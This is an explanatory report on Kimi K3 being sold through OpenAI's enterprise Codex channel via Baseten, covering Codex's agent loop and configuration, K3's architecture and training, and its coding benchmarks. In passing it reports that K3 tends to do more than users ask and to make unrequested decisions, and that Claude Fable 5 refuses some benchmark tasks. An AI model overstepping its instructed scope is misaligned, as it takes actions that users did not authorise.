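# Kimi K3 in OpenAI's enterprise Codex channel

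## What was announced and who was involved

From 30 September 2026, companies with an enterprise contract at OpenAI could use Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing and changing software. They could charge this use to money they had already committed to spend with OpenAI. Baseten, an American company that runs AI models for other businesses, announced the arrangement and supplies the computing. Baseten had published instructions for using K3 in Codex two months earlier, and the new arrangement changed how customers could pay for it. Until then, they needed an account with Baseten or another host, which in a large company tends to mean signing a new supplier contract and going through the purchasing department. TechNode, in *Kimi K3 enters OpenAI’s enterprise Codex channel and billing system* (2026), reported that customers no longer needed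 the separate contract.

The news is dated both 29 and 30 September because of the time difference. Philip Kiely, an engineer at Baseten, posted it on social media, and the Chinese financial news service 新浪财经 (2026), or Sina Finance, carried his post at 08:42 Beijing time on 30 September. It was still the afternoon of 29 September in San Francisco, the day of DevDay, OpenAI's annual developer conference.

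### The four parties

The model comes from Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi series and lets other companies host its models. Baseten already offered an earlier one, Kimi K2.5, in February 2026. K3 followed in July. Moonshot gave Baseten the K3 files before the public release, and Baseten thanked Moonshot for this in *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3*. By October Moonshot had a successor, K3.1 Pro. Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) described it as a further-trained version of K3. According to 凤凰网's *中国大模型首次！Kimi K3进入OpenAI企业付费结算体系* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Ifeng, Amazon had earlier added K3 to Bedrock, its service for renting models, and shares the revenue with Moonshot. None of the reports on the Codex arrangement mentions a similar payment from Baseten.

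OpenAI supplies Codex and the contract with the customer. The contract matters because of the OpenAI Marketplace, a catalogue that OpenAI opened at DevDay. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, described it as a list of approved partner software that eligible enterprise customers can buy with part of their existing OpenAI commitments. 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a running account of the conference, gives the number of partners as 32. Baseten's place among them is of interest mainly because it sells access there to models that compete with OpenAI's own.

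Baseten runs K3. Tuhin Srivastava, Amir Haghighat, Pankaj Gupta and Philip Howes founded the company in San Francisco in 2019, according to a profile by Contrary Research. They first tried to spare data scientists the engineering work of turning a trained model into an application, but this brought in almost no revenue through the end of 2022. In 2023 they focused on inference, which means running models after training. Revenue reached $2.7 million that year and grew sixfold in fiscal 2024. For most of this time, customers brought their own models. Baseten did not start selling ready-made access to other developers' models, as it does with K3, until May 2025.

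Baseten owns no data centres. It rents machines from cloud companies such as Amazon and Google and moves work between them as demand changes. Its customers in early 2026 included Notion, Clay and Cursor, which makes its own coding tool. Investors valued Baseten at $5 billion in January 2026, and in June it announced a further $1.5 billion of funding at a valuation of $13 billion. Srivastava has described part of his market as people who pay OpenAI and Anthropic millions of dollars a quarter and wonder how to save money. Baseten was therefore selling companies an alternative to OpenAI well before they could pay for it from their OpenAI budgets.

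The demand comes from enterprise customers, which have software that needs work and budgets they have already committed. The reports of 30 September do not name any such customer or give the number that had asked for K3.

### Models, tokens and hosts

K3 is an open-weight model, which means that anyone may download and run its trained parameters, subject to its licence. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds, and K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. A company with enough hardware can run the model on a network with no outside connection. OpenAI does not release the weights of GPT-6 Astra, so customers can only send requests to a service that OpenAI operates or has approved. Press reports often call models like K3 "open source", although that phrase can suggest that the developer has also published its training data and code.

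Models read and write text in tokens, which are often only part of a word. "Unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able". Customers pay by the token. *Kimi K3*, a page from Doubleword, another company that hosts the model, lists $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written for immediate answers. At those rates, a coding session in which K3 reads two million tokens and writes 100,000 costs $6 for the reading and $1.50 for the writing. Reading tends to make up most of a coding agent's bill because the model has to keep rereading the relevant files and the record of its earlier steps.

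Few companies would want to run K3 on their own machines. At four bits per parameter, its 2.8 trillion parameters fill about 1.4 terabytes, so the operator has to spread the model over many graphics processors (GPUs) and maintain them all. Developers of very large models often reduce computation with a mixture of experts, a design in which the model uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. For example, a layer might contain 100 blocks of parameters, called "experts", and a small router that picks 4 of them for each token. The layer then does about a twenty-fifth of the work that all 100 would require. The operator still has to keep all 100 in memory, because the router may pick a different 4 for the next token. This favours large hosts, which can share one loaded copy among many customers.

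Such a host is an inference provider, a company that runs trained models on its own or rented hardware and sells access to them. In an interview for WorkOS's *Baseten is betting big on open source models* (2026), Kiely summed up the job as getting the GPU, putting the model on it and making it run fast, and said each part takes years of effort. A customer's program sends text to a Baseten web address with an access key and the model's name, and receives the answer. The address for K3 accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so a developer whose program already calls an OpenAI model has little to rewrite.

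Baseten offers zero data retention by default on its model service, meaning it promises not to store prompts and outputs after answering a request. It also promises not to train on them. Prompts still leave the customer's network, so if a developer accidentally includes a file with a database password, Baseten's servers will process the password, but no copy should remain in a log for an intruder to find later. Baseten's July instructions for K3 include the stronger claim that the company never sees a customer's prompts. This makes sense if it refers to Baseten's staff, since its servers have to process the prompts.

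### Why K3 fits into Codex

A model only produces text. To open files or run programs, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, runs its commands and returns the results. DoNews' *OpenAI把Codex“拆开卖了”* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, and lists the harness's work as running the agent's loop, executing tools, handling log-ins and tracking the task's state. The web, command-line, code-editor and Mac versions of Codex all use the same harness.

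When a developer tells Codex to repair a failing test, Codex sends the instruction to the model with a list of the available tools. The model might reply with a command to open a particular file. Codex opens the file and sends back the contents. The model then replies with a change to the code, and Codex makes the change, runs the test and returns the result. This continues until the test passes or the developer stops it. A model from a company other than OpenAI can do the same job if it produces commands in a form that Codex can execute, though that doesn't guarantee it will do the job well.

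Baseten's *How to run Kimi K3 in any harness* describes how this worked in July. A developer installed Baseten Switch, a small Mac program that sits between Codex and the models. Turning it on sent requests to K3 on Baseten's service instead of to OpenAI's models. The developer could also split the work, giving planning to one model and routine edits to a cheaper one. Baseten charged for the requests sent to its service.

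Baseten runs a copy of the weights on GPUs it rents, so neither the developer's request nor the answer passes through Moonshot's servers. The developer's source code therefore goes to an American company rather than a Chinese one, as it would with a service that Moonshot operates. The arrangement depends on this difference, because many businesses that would refuse to send code to Moonshot could at least consider sending it to Baseten. Some reason for caution remains, since anything that Moonshot's training put into the weights is still there when Baseten runs them. It is also unclear from the reports of 30 September whether a request that a customer pays for from its OpenAI commitment passes through OpenAI's systems on its way to Baseten.

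### Money already promised

A spending commitment is an amount a customer contracts to spend with a supplier over a set period, often in return for a lower price. For example, a company might have committed $5 million to OpenAI for the year and used $3.5 million by October. Depending on the contract, it may lose any of the remaining $1.5 million it doesn't use. If it can spend some of that on K3, the model costs it nothing beyond what it already owed. If it would have used the full $5 million on OpenAI's products anyway, spending on K3 takes money from those products, and the benefit is mostly convenience.

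Cloud companies sold this way before OpenAI did, and OpenAI sells through their marketplaces. Oracle lets organisations apply eligible credits to OpenAI's models and to Codex. Since November, purchases of ChatGPT Enterprise can count toward a customer's spending commitment to Amazon's cloud business, AWS (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Enterprise now available in AWS Marketplace*). Colleen Kapase, OpenAI's head of partnerships, told Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy*, that the attraction is the cloud companies' loyal customers, who have large budgets already committed. In the OpenAI Marketplace, OpenAI instead holds the committed budget, and companies such as Baseten come to it for access.

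### What the headlines ran together

Chinese coverage of the announcement was quick and mostly short, and the headlines emphasized different things. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI Codex支持原生调用GLM-5.3 Flash与Kimi K3等模型* led with Codex's support for K3, as if this were a new product feature. 新浪网's *Kimi K3接入OpenAI Codex企业通道，中国大模型首次进入OpenAI企业付费结算体系* (2026) led with K3's entry into OpenAI's billing system. A reader who saw only the headlines could have concluded that OpenAI had adopted a Chinese model as one of its own.

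K3 has worked in Codex since July. It is also on sale through OpenAI, since Baseten is a Marketplace partner and customers can pay its charges from an OpenAI commitment. 凤凰网's *中国大模型首次进入OpenAI企业付费结算体系，Kimi K3接入Codex企业通道* (2026) described Baseten as one of the first partners there to offer inference on open models. Moonshot, not OpenAI, trained K3, and Baseten operates it; none of these reports describes OpenAI as running it. Tibo Sottiaux, one of the main developers of Codex, reposted Kiely's message and added, in the Chinese version carried by Sina Finance, that he was proud of this and that openness was the way forward. His post was the most direct endorsement from OpenAI's side, but a senior employee's approval of a partner's product does not establish whether OpenAI has tested K3 or would answer for its faults.

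The offer is a slightly odd fit for OpenAI's catalogue. OpenAI's job advertisement *Head of Marketplace* describes the products that customers will find in the marketplace as "built on and with OpenAI’s models". K3 isn't built on or with those models, although a customer who uses it in Codex is still using an OpenAI product.

The claim that K3 was the first Chinese open model to enter OpenAI's enterprise billing is also slightly inaccurate. Kiely's post named it alongside GLM-5.3 Flash, from another Chinese company, Zhipu. Based on that post, the two arrived together, although the headlines focused on K3.

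### Main dates

OpenAI had been opening Codex to outside developers in stages since 2025, by DoNews' account, long before K3 existed.

- April 2025: OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex.
- May 2025: OpenAI launches the cloud version of Codex. Baseten begins to sell ready-made access to open-weight models.
- October 2025: OpenAI releases the Codex SDK, a toolkit for building Codex into other software.
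- February 2026: OpenAI presents the Codex App Server.
- July 2026: Moonshot releases Kimi K3, and Baseten hosts it from the first day.
- 30 July 2026: Baseten's instructions for using K3 in Codex are available.
- By the end of September 2026: Amazon adds K3 to Bedrock.
- September 2026: OpenAI launches the Agents API, which offers the abilities behind Codex as a cloud service.
- 29 and 30 September 2026: OpenAI opens the OpenAI Marketplace, and Baseten announces that enterprises can pay for K3 from their OpenAI commitments.
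- 23 October 2026: Moonshot presents Kimi K3.1 Pro and promises its weights for 4 November.
- 9 November 2026: OpenAI begins to sell ChatGPT Enterprise, which includes Codex, through AWS Marketplace.

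## April 2025 to September 2026: how Codex came to run other companies' models

OpenAI first used the name Codex in 2021, for a model that turned plain language into code. It dropped that model in 2023, according to the May 2025 article *Your Robot Dev Team*, and later reused the name for its coding agent. Gabriel Chua, an engineer at OpenAI, divides the agent into a model, a harness and "surfaces", the programs through which people use it (quoted in Willison, 2026, *How I think about Codex*).

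Most of what OpenAI announced about opening Codex was about letting other companies put it inside their own products. Developers could choose another company's model by naming that company's service in a settings file. This is how K3 came to run in Codex.

### From command-line tool to hosted service

In April 2025, OpenAI released Codex CLI, which runs in a terminal on the developer's own computer. Its source code was public from the start, so anyone could see how it ran commands and modify the program. A cloud version followed a month later. Developers give it access to a whole code repository, and Codex edits the code and runs the tests for each task on a separate, isolated machine.

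OpenAI moved Codex from preview to general availability at DevDay on 6 October 2025 (Vaughan, 2026, *OpenAI DevDay 2026*). The Codex software development kit (SDK), a code library, dates from the same month. It lets another program start a Codex task, read the result and resume the task later. In *OpenAI把Codex“拆开卖了”*, published on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, 字母AI judged the SDK a good fit for background scripts but awkward for a full application in which people watch the agent work.

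The App Server, which OpenAI described publicly on 4 February 2026, filled that gap. *Unlocking the Codex harness* (Chen, 2026) traces it to the Codex extension for VS Code, a popular code editor. OpenAI's engineers wanted the extension to use the same loop as the terminal version and to show progress and proposed edits. They tried MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools, but it suited the editor badly, so they wrote their own protocol. The App Server runs the harness as a background process that exchanges messages with the editor in both directions. If Codex needs permission to run a command, for example, the App Server sends the editor a request and pauses the work until the user allows or refuses it.

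In August OpenAI began to present all this as a platform. *Codex as a platform* (Bonamy and Choi, 2026) is dated 14 August, though OpenAI's own index of posts lists it under 19 August. It says that the harness, which is the software around the model, and the means of connecting to it are open source, but that access to models and managed services is separate. This distinction matters for K3, since OpenAI was charging for the model but not for the harness.

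The Agents API, in public beta since 10 September, runs the harness on OpenAI's servers. A developer specifies the task, the tools and the machine where commands should run. That machine can belong to OpenAI, the developer or a partner such as Cloudflare. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) uses GPT-6 Astra in all its code samples and does not offer other companies' models. Developers who wanted K3 still had to run the harness themselves.

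The Codex harness was already public before DevDay on 29 September, although 凤凰网 listed its open-sourcing among the announcements there. Chen had pointed readers to its code in the public repository in February, and Bonamy and Choi had called it open source in August.

### One task from request to result

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a small job through the harness. In the example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to the README, the file that introduces a software project.

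1. Codex builds a request. It contains general instructions for a coding agent, a list of tools with the arguments each one takes, and a list of messages. The messages describe the current folder and the limits on what Codex may do, such as which folders it may write to. The user's sentence comes last.
2. Codex sends the request to a web address that accepts the Responses API, OpenAI's format for talking to a model.
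3. The model's reply is a tool call. It names the "shell" tool, which runs commands, and gives the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The call carries an identification number.
4. Codex runs the command on the user's computer and collects the output.
5. Codex adds the call and its output to the end of the message list, both with the same number, and sends the whole list again.
6. The model now has the text of the README and can reply with another call, this time to edit the file. Codex carries it out and reports back in the same way.
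7. When a reply contains a message and no further tool call, Codex shows the message to the user and stops.

Codex can use a different model if that model is served at the address in step 2. Bolin states that users can change this address and that Codex works with any service that implements the Responses API.

Codex sends the entire history with every request. If the first request contains 15,000 tokens and every step adds 2,000, the fiftieth request contains 113,000 tokens, and the fifty requests together come to 3.2 million. OpenAI's interface can avoid this repetition by storing the conversation on the server, but Codex does not use that option. Bolin says that resending the history is simpler for whoever runs the server, and that customers with zero data retention don't want a stored conversation. Both reasons also apply to an outside host such as Baseten, which promises not to keep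 prompts.

Prompt caching reduces the computation this repetition requires. If a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the last one, the server can reuse its earlier computation and process only what is new. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, Dubach (2026) logged 115 requests to K3 from Claude Code, Anthropic's rival to Codex. They contained 13.64 million prompt tokens, or about 119,000 per request, and nearly 95% came from the cache.

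### What another model has to support

The Responses API was the main obstacle for some time. Most outside services offered only Chat Completions, an older OpenAI format that much of the industry had copied, as OpenAI acknowledged in a comment in Codex's code. Codex accepted both formats through 2025. In December, OpenAI's *Added deprecation notice for "chat" wire_api (#7897)* made Codex warn users of outside services that support for Chat Completions would end in early February 2026. The change that removed this support, labeled "chore", deleted 2,931 lines of code and added 268.

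OpenAI therefore narrowed the ways Codex could connect to models in the same month it presented the App Server. Vaughan (2026) reports in *The August 2026 Deprecation Wave* that the change improved caching and raised scores on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. But one user reported on OpenAI's public discussion page, *Deprecating chat/completions support in Codex*, that the latest version of LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, did not work with Codex 0.92.0 through the new format.

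Services that offer only Chat Completions can still work with Codex through a translator, a small program that converts requests and replies. *Generic OpenAI-compatible Providers*, from the documentation for one such program, mimo2codex, warns that an outdated translator can strip new fields from a request and recommends connecting directly when the service accepts the Responses format.

The streaming format has to match as well. A server sends its reply as a series of small labelled events. Codex uses some of them to display text as it arrives and turns others into entries for the next request. If a server got only the display events right, Codex would show the text but receive no command to run.

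The model itself has to keep producing valid tool calls for a long time. Vaughan warns in *Kimi K3 and the Largest Open-Weight Model Yet* that a model with good benchmark scores may still fail at the fortieth call because it has lost track of what the files now contain. Length alone should not be a problem for K3, which accepts up to a million tokens, several times what Dubach's requests needed on average.

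Even when the basic loop works, some Codex features, such as web search, depend on OpenAI's servers. The shell tool is part of Codex and works with any model that can call it, but OpenAI supplies the search tool through its side of the Responses API. With an outside host, either the host or the developer has to provide search.

When a session's history passes a set length, Codex compacts it, replacing it with a shorter version. Codex originally did this by asking the model for a summary, which K3 could presumably write. It now uses a dedicated endpoint in OpenAI's API that returns a shortened, partly encrypted history. A host without an equivalent endpoint would have to rely on the older method.

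OpenAI also returns its models' reasoning in encrypted form. Codex includes it in the next request, and OpenAI's server decrypts it so that the model can continue from its earlier thinking. K3 can do the same only if its host returns the reasoning in a form that Codex will send back. Otherwise K3 begins each step with the earlier commands and results but not the reasoning behind them. Baseten's instructions for K3 do not cover compaction or how its service passes reasoning between steps.

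The Codex setting for how much a model reasons before it answers can also fail. A user might choose "low" for simple edits, but in July K3 always reasoned at its maximum. According to Vaughan's article on K3, a host might ignore the "low" setting or return an error. If the host ignores it, the user pays for reasoning they tried to avoid.

The limits on what Codex may do still apply when the model changes, because Codex enforces them on the user's computer. Its sandbox restricts the files and network connections that a command can reach, and it covers shell commands from both K3 and OpenAI's models. The sandbox does not cover tools that a user has added through MCP, whichever model calls them.

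### Pointing Codex at K3 by hand

A developer who had an account with a suitable host could add K3 to Codex's settings file, `config.toml`, with six lines:

```toml
model = "kimi-k3"
model_provider = "k3_host"

[model_providers.k3_host]
name = "Kimi K3 at an outside host"
base_url = "ADDRESS_FROM_THE_HOST"
env_key = "K3_HOST_KEY"
```

The first line names the model, and the exact name varies by host. The second selects a provider, which the remaining lines define. `base_url` is the web address the host supplies. `env_key` names an environment variable, stored outside the file, that holds the access key, so sharing the file doesn't expose the key. The developer can replace `k3_host` with any short name except `openai`, `ollama` and `lmstudio`, which OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* reserves for built-in providers.

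*Codex config.toml (2026)*, a guide that the software company Morph updated in October, uses the same settings. It also covers `wire_api`, which sets the format. The example leaves this setting out because "responses" is now the default and the only value that Codex accepts. A developer can keep K3's settings in a separate profile file and load it only for certain sessions.

Older setup instructions may not work as written. Vaughan's July article on K3 uses `api_key_env` where OpenAI's documentation has `env_key`. It also connects Codex directly to Moonshot's service, which he said accepted only Chat Completions. He wrote that Codex would translate between the formats, but Codex had dropped support for Chat Completions in February, as he noted in an August article. Anyone following the July instructions would probably have needed a separate translator or a host that accepts the Responses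 format.

### Baseten Switch

Baseten Switch, the Mac program that redirects Codex's requests, spared developers most of this. After installing it, a developer entered `baseten-switch codex on` and started Codex with a profile named "baseten". Baseten does not explain how K3's replies reached Codex in the Responses format; presumably Switch or the service behind it put them in that format.

For jobs split between models, Baseten recommended K3 for the main agent, which plans and reviews, and GLM-5.2 Fast for the subagents that carry out pieces of the plan. GLM-5.2 Fast is a version of another Chinese open-weight model. A dashboard showed each model's speed and cost and estimated what the same tokens would have cost with the harness's usual model, but it could not show whether the code was good.

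An icon in the menu bar turned Switch on and off during a session. This was convenient, but switching in the middle of a task had two drawbacks that Baseten's instructions don't mention. First, Bolin lists changing models among the things that make the cache useless, and a new host would have nothing cached anyway. With prompts as long as Dubach's, K3 would have to process about 119,000 tokens from the beginning. Second, K3 would lack the reasoning from earlier steps, since only OpenAI can decrypt it. Users can avoid both problems by switching between tasks.

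### How much the harness affects results

In a comparison published by OpenAI, Bonamy and Choi report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. With a harness that kept the model's reasoning between steps and compacted long histories, it scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. Puzzle games differ from software work, so the size of the gain may not carry over. But Codex relies on OpenAI's servers for both retained reasoning and compaction, so a company that connects K3 to Codex could miss some of the harness's benefits.

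On the Agents API launch page, Jack Weissenberger of Ciridae, a customer, says the company's evaluation score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 with the new service. This result is harder to use as evidence because he does not say what the evaluation measured or whether Ciridae changed its model at the same time.

In the one direct comparison that Vaughan cites, K3 scored 67.5 on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, in Moonshot's own harness and 67.3 in mini-SWE-agent, a much simpler one. The gap of 0.2 points suggests that the choice between these two harnesses has little effect on K3, though Vaughan takes it as a sign that the harness matters enormously. He also warns that K3's work can get worse when a harness compacts the history in a way that doesn't suit the model.

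Moonshot is more cautious about K3 than the DeepSWE scores would require. Dubach notes that the limitations it lists include sensitivity to the surrounding software and a tendency to do more than the user asked. His trial of K3 in Claude Code went fairly well. The model felt slow at first, but within an hour he stopped noticing that he was using a different one. He still preferred Anthropic's Opus for difficult work, partly because it was less likely to make decisions he had not asked for.

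Neither he nor Vaughan measured K3 in Codex. Vaughan advises giving both models the same contained task in one's own code and judging the results by the project's tests. For a particular company, that is probably better evidence than any of these scores.

### What companies still had to arrange

Until the end of September, customers paid the host directly for K3. A company with money left in its OpenAI commitment could not spend it on K3, even though its developers were working in an OpenAI product.

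Oversight was also harder because the settings and access key were on each developer's machine, and a developer could change the model by editing one file or clicking in the menu bar. Switch calculated its usage figures locally, which protected the developer's privacy but left administrators without a shared record of who sent code to which model, and OpenAI could not supply that record for requests it never received.

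In addition to its contract with OpenAI, the company needed terms with the host on matters such as data retention and liability. Baseten advertised a set-up time of under five minutes. That is realistic for someone working alone, but a large company also needs time to approve a new supplier.

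## July 2026: Moonshot releases Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released K3 through its apps, its coding agent Kimi Code and its paid developer API. Its launch post, *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence* (2026), said the weights would follow by 27 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted on launch day that most developers could not yet inspect the model, modify it or run it themselves.

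According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot released the weights on 27 July under its own licence, with a 47-page technical report. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives 26 July, probably because of the time difference. Reported launch dates also differ, probably for the same reason, with The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) giving 17 July.

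Most of the excitement about K3 came before Moonshot released the weights. Elon Musk called the results "Impressive", according to 凤凰网's *Kimi K3实测* (2026). genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who wrote that "frontier open-weight models are now real", and adds that Moonshot ran so short of computing power that it paused new subscriptions. Many people compared K3 to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that had caused a similar stir. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) found that both models came close to the best of their time on popular benchmarks, but that Moonshot had not priced K3 as a cheap substitute. Axios was more careful than most and warned that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate how reliably K3 handled real work.

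### A much larger model than K2

K3 is the Kimi series' first large increase in size since K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025. K2 had 1 trillion parameters and used 32 billion of them for each token, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes the next major version, which added image input and a way to split a task among agents working in parallel. K2.6 and K2.7 Code followed. The models from K2 through K2.6 all had 1 trillion parameters.

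According to genaiassembling's summary, Moonshot argued for a larger model by saying that developers of open models had spent two years on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning and had neglected size. Most of their models still had around a trillion parameters.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Moonshot's model card and the abstract of its technical report both give the second figure, as does *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* for the released configuration. An earlier article, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, had estimated 50 billion. K3 is a mixture of experts, and each of its expert layers picks 16 of 896 experts for a token. The estimate probably came from multiplying 2.8 trillion by 16/896, which gives 50 billion.

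That estimate left out the parts of the model that every token passes through, whose size can be worked out from the dimensions on the model card. An expert consists of three tables of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or about 33 million parameters. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, the experts hold about 2.72 trillion parameters, and the 16 that a token uses in each layer hold 49 billion in total. The other 55 billion or so parameters that a token uses are in those parts, which include the attention layers and two "shared" experts in each expert layer. K3 therefore does roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as K2.

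### How K3 handles long sessions

Attention is the part of a model that brings in information from earlier text. In ordinary attention, the model stores two lists of numbers for every token: a key, which it uses for matching, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. For each new token, it computes a query, compares that query with every stored key and combines the values of the keys that match best. The millionth token therefore needs a million comparisons in each layer, and the stored keys and values take up more memory with every token.

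This is expensive for coding agents, since Codex sends the whole history of a task with every request. K3 reduces the cost with Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which replaces the growing store with a table of fixed size. codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, works through the report and the published code. Each KDA layer has 96 "heads" that run side by side, and each head keeps one table, S, of 128 by 128 numbers. For a new token with key k, value v and query q, the head does the following:

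1. It multiplies each row of S by a retention rate between 0 and 1, so that older information fades. Every row has its own rate, which the model computes afresh for each token.
2. It looks up what S now returns for the key: r = kᵀS.
3. It adds a correction to the table: S becomes S + βk(v − r). The number β sets how much of the difference to write.
4. It reads the output for the query: qᵀS.

A simplified example shows why the third step matters. Suppose a program has a time limit of 30 seconds, Codex later changes it to 60, and one row of the table holds only this setting. With a retention rate of 0.9, the 30 has faded to 27 by the time the new value arrives. If β is 1, the head adds the difference of 33, and the table returns 60. An older design that added new values without fading or correcting the old ones would return 90. Real tables don't store settings this neatly, but the example shows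 how KDA can replace outdated information, which a coding agent produces every time it edits a file.

Some evidence for KDA comes from outside Moonshot. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on an unrelated model, compares KDA with Gated DeltaNet, a similar method that fades the whole table at a single rate. In trials on models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, KDA improved mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and the developers adopted it. They did not report a coding score for this comparison.

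A table of fixed size can't reproduce every detail of a long history. The KDA tables may no longer hold, for example, the exact name of a function from a file that Codex opened 400,000 tokens earlier. So 24 of K3's 93 layers use a compressed form of full attention called multi-head latent attention, and the other 69 use KDA. The full-attention layers come at every fourth position, with an extra one at the end.

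By codepointer's figures, this mix needs 27,648 bytes of memory per token plus a fixed 222 mebibytes per request, if the host stores the numbers at 16 bits. A request of 119,000 tokens, the average in Dubach's trial of K3 in Claude Code, would take about 3.5 gigabytes, compared with nearly 13 if all 93 layers used full attention. A host can therefore keep more long sessions in memory at once. The mix uses more memory than full attention for requests under about 2,900 tokens, but coding agents rarely send requests that short.

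KDA complicates prompt caching. With ordinary attention, the server can reuse the stored keys and values up to the point where the new prompt differs from the earlier one. A KDA table mixes all the earlier tokens, so the server can only resume from a point where it saved a copy of the table. Moonshot wrote caching code for this and contributed it to vLLM, an open-source program for running models. Moonshot reports that more than 90% of input in coding work on its own service comes from the cache.

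K3's second new feature, Attention Residuals, lets a layer draw selectively on the output of earlier groups of layers. Usually a layer receives only a running total of everything before it. The link to coding is less direct. Moonshot says K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computation into capability, but it credits that gain to Attention Residuals, KDA, the new expert design and better training data together, so the figure doesn't measure the contribution of any one of them.

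### Context, images and reasoning

K3 accepts up to 1,048,576 tokens at once, enough for a large set of files and a long record of commands. But using more context doesn't always improve results. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, K3 scored 91.2 when the harness shortened the history at 300,000 tokens and 90.4 when it kept everything. This is mildly encouraging for the use of K3 in Codex, which also shortens long histories, although web research differs from programming and Codex's method of shortening may be less suitable.

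K3 can read images as well as text. A separate part of the model, with 401 million parameters, converts images into a form that the rest can process. In coding, this is most useful for work on interfaces. An agent can take a screenshot of a web page it has just built, see that a menu covers the heading, and fix the layout. K3 produces only text, so it makes these fixes by writing code.

The model card now lists "low" and "high" reasoning settings as well as "max", which was the only one at launch and is still the default. Artificial Analysis reports that on Moonshot's service, the first words of an answer took 74 seconds to arrive at "max" and 6 seconds at "low". The longer wait might be worthwhile for tracking down an intermittent fault, but hardly for renaming a variable.

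K3's dependence on its earlier reasoning matters more for Codex. Moonshot trained K3 on conversations that included all of its previous reasoning, and requires developers to send this reasoning back with each request. Moonshot warns that output quality may become "highly unstable" if a harness leaves some of it out. It gives the same warning about switching to K3 mid-session from another model, which Baseten Switch allows. It recommends using a harness with proven compatibility, such as Kimi Code.

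Moonshot says K3 tends to do more than the user asked because it was trained on long and difficult tasks. The company suggests setting firmer limits in the system prompt or in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. For example, a developer who wants only one failing test fixed might need to tell the agent there not to change other files.

### Training

Much of the training after the first stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to good results. According to codepointer, Moonshot ran this agent training in 51 million small, isolated virtual machines, where K3 could run commands without affecting anything else. The technical report describes attempts of up to a million tokens, with a system that saves the state of the machines during each attempt. These conditions resemble a long Codex task, in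 which an early mistake may only show up many commands later.

Moonshot also trained K3 to work with weights stored at about four bits each, starting with the first round of training on example answers. Many developers compress a model only after training, which can make it slightly worse. A host that runs K3's published weights unchanged avoids this loss because K3 adapted to the lower precision during training.

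### The coding benchmarks

Moonshot published scores for K3 on dozens of tests. The model card's results for four of the main coding tests are below. Moonshot ran all four on K3 itself, in Kimi Code at maximum reasoning. Most of the other scores come from outside sources, including the testing company Vals AI and Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares models from many developers.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Source of the two US scores |
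|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 67.5 | 73.0 | 70.0 | DeepSWE's official leaderboard |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 88.8 | 88.0 | OpenAI, using Codex, for Sol; Artificial Analysis, using the harness Terminus 2, for Fable 5 |
| ProgramBench | 77.8 | 77.6 | 76.8 | Vals AI |
| FrontierSWE | 81.2 | 71.3 | 86.6 | Moonshot, using Codex, for Sol; FrontierSWE for Fable 5 |

In July, OpenAI's best model was GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's was Claude Fable 5. When Fable 5 refuses a request, Anthropic's service sometimes passes it to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so a few of the Fable 5 scores partly reflect the weaker model.

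On DeepSWE, K3's score of 67.3 with mini-SWE-agent is fairer to compare with the US models' scores than the 67.5 in the table, because it comes from the same official leaderboard as theirs. With that score, K3 is 5.7 points behind Sol and 0.3 ahead of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's previous model, so the order is the same with either harness.

The results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a command-line terminal, are less reassuring. Moonshot reported a score of 88.3 for K3, but Artificial Analysis measured 85.0. For rival models, Moonshot used the best score it could find in any harness. It listed Fable 5 at 84.6 in the launch post and 88.0 on the later model card. Readers in July therefore saw K3 nearly four points ahead of Fable 5. If Artificial Analysis used the same harness for both models, K3 was actually three points behind.

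Differences of that size make the close results hard to interpret. K3 leads Sol by 0.2 on ProgramBench, which tests whether a model can complete a complex programming job from start to finish, and that result is better read as a tie. The gap on FrontierSWE is ten points, but this is the only one of the four tests where Moonshot ran OpenAI's model itself, so an outside run would make the result more convincing.

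On SWE-Marathon, another coding test, K3 scored 42.0, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 40.0, Sol at 39.0 and Fable 5 at 35.0. Moonshot ran K3 and the Claude models in Claude Code and Sol in Codex. It later updated the launch post to say that it had adapted the graphics-processor tasks to a different chip, and that Fable 5 had triggered its fallback on 35% of the tasks. Moonshot acknowledged on the model card that this may have lowered Fable 5's score. K3's lead over Fable 5 on this test is therefore weak evidence that K3 is better at coding.

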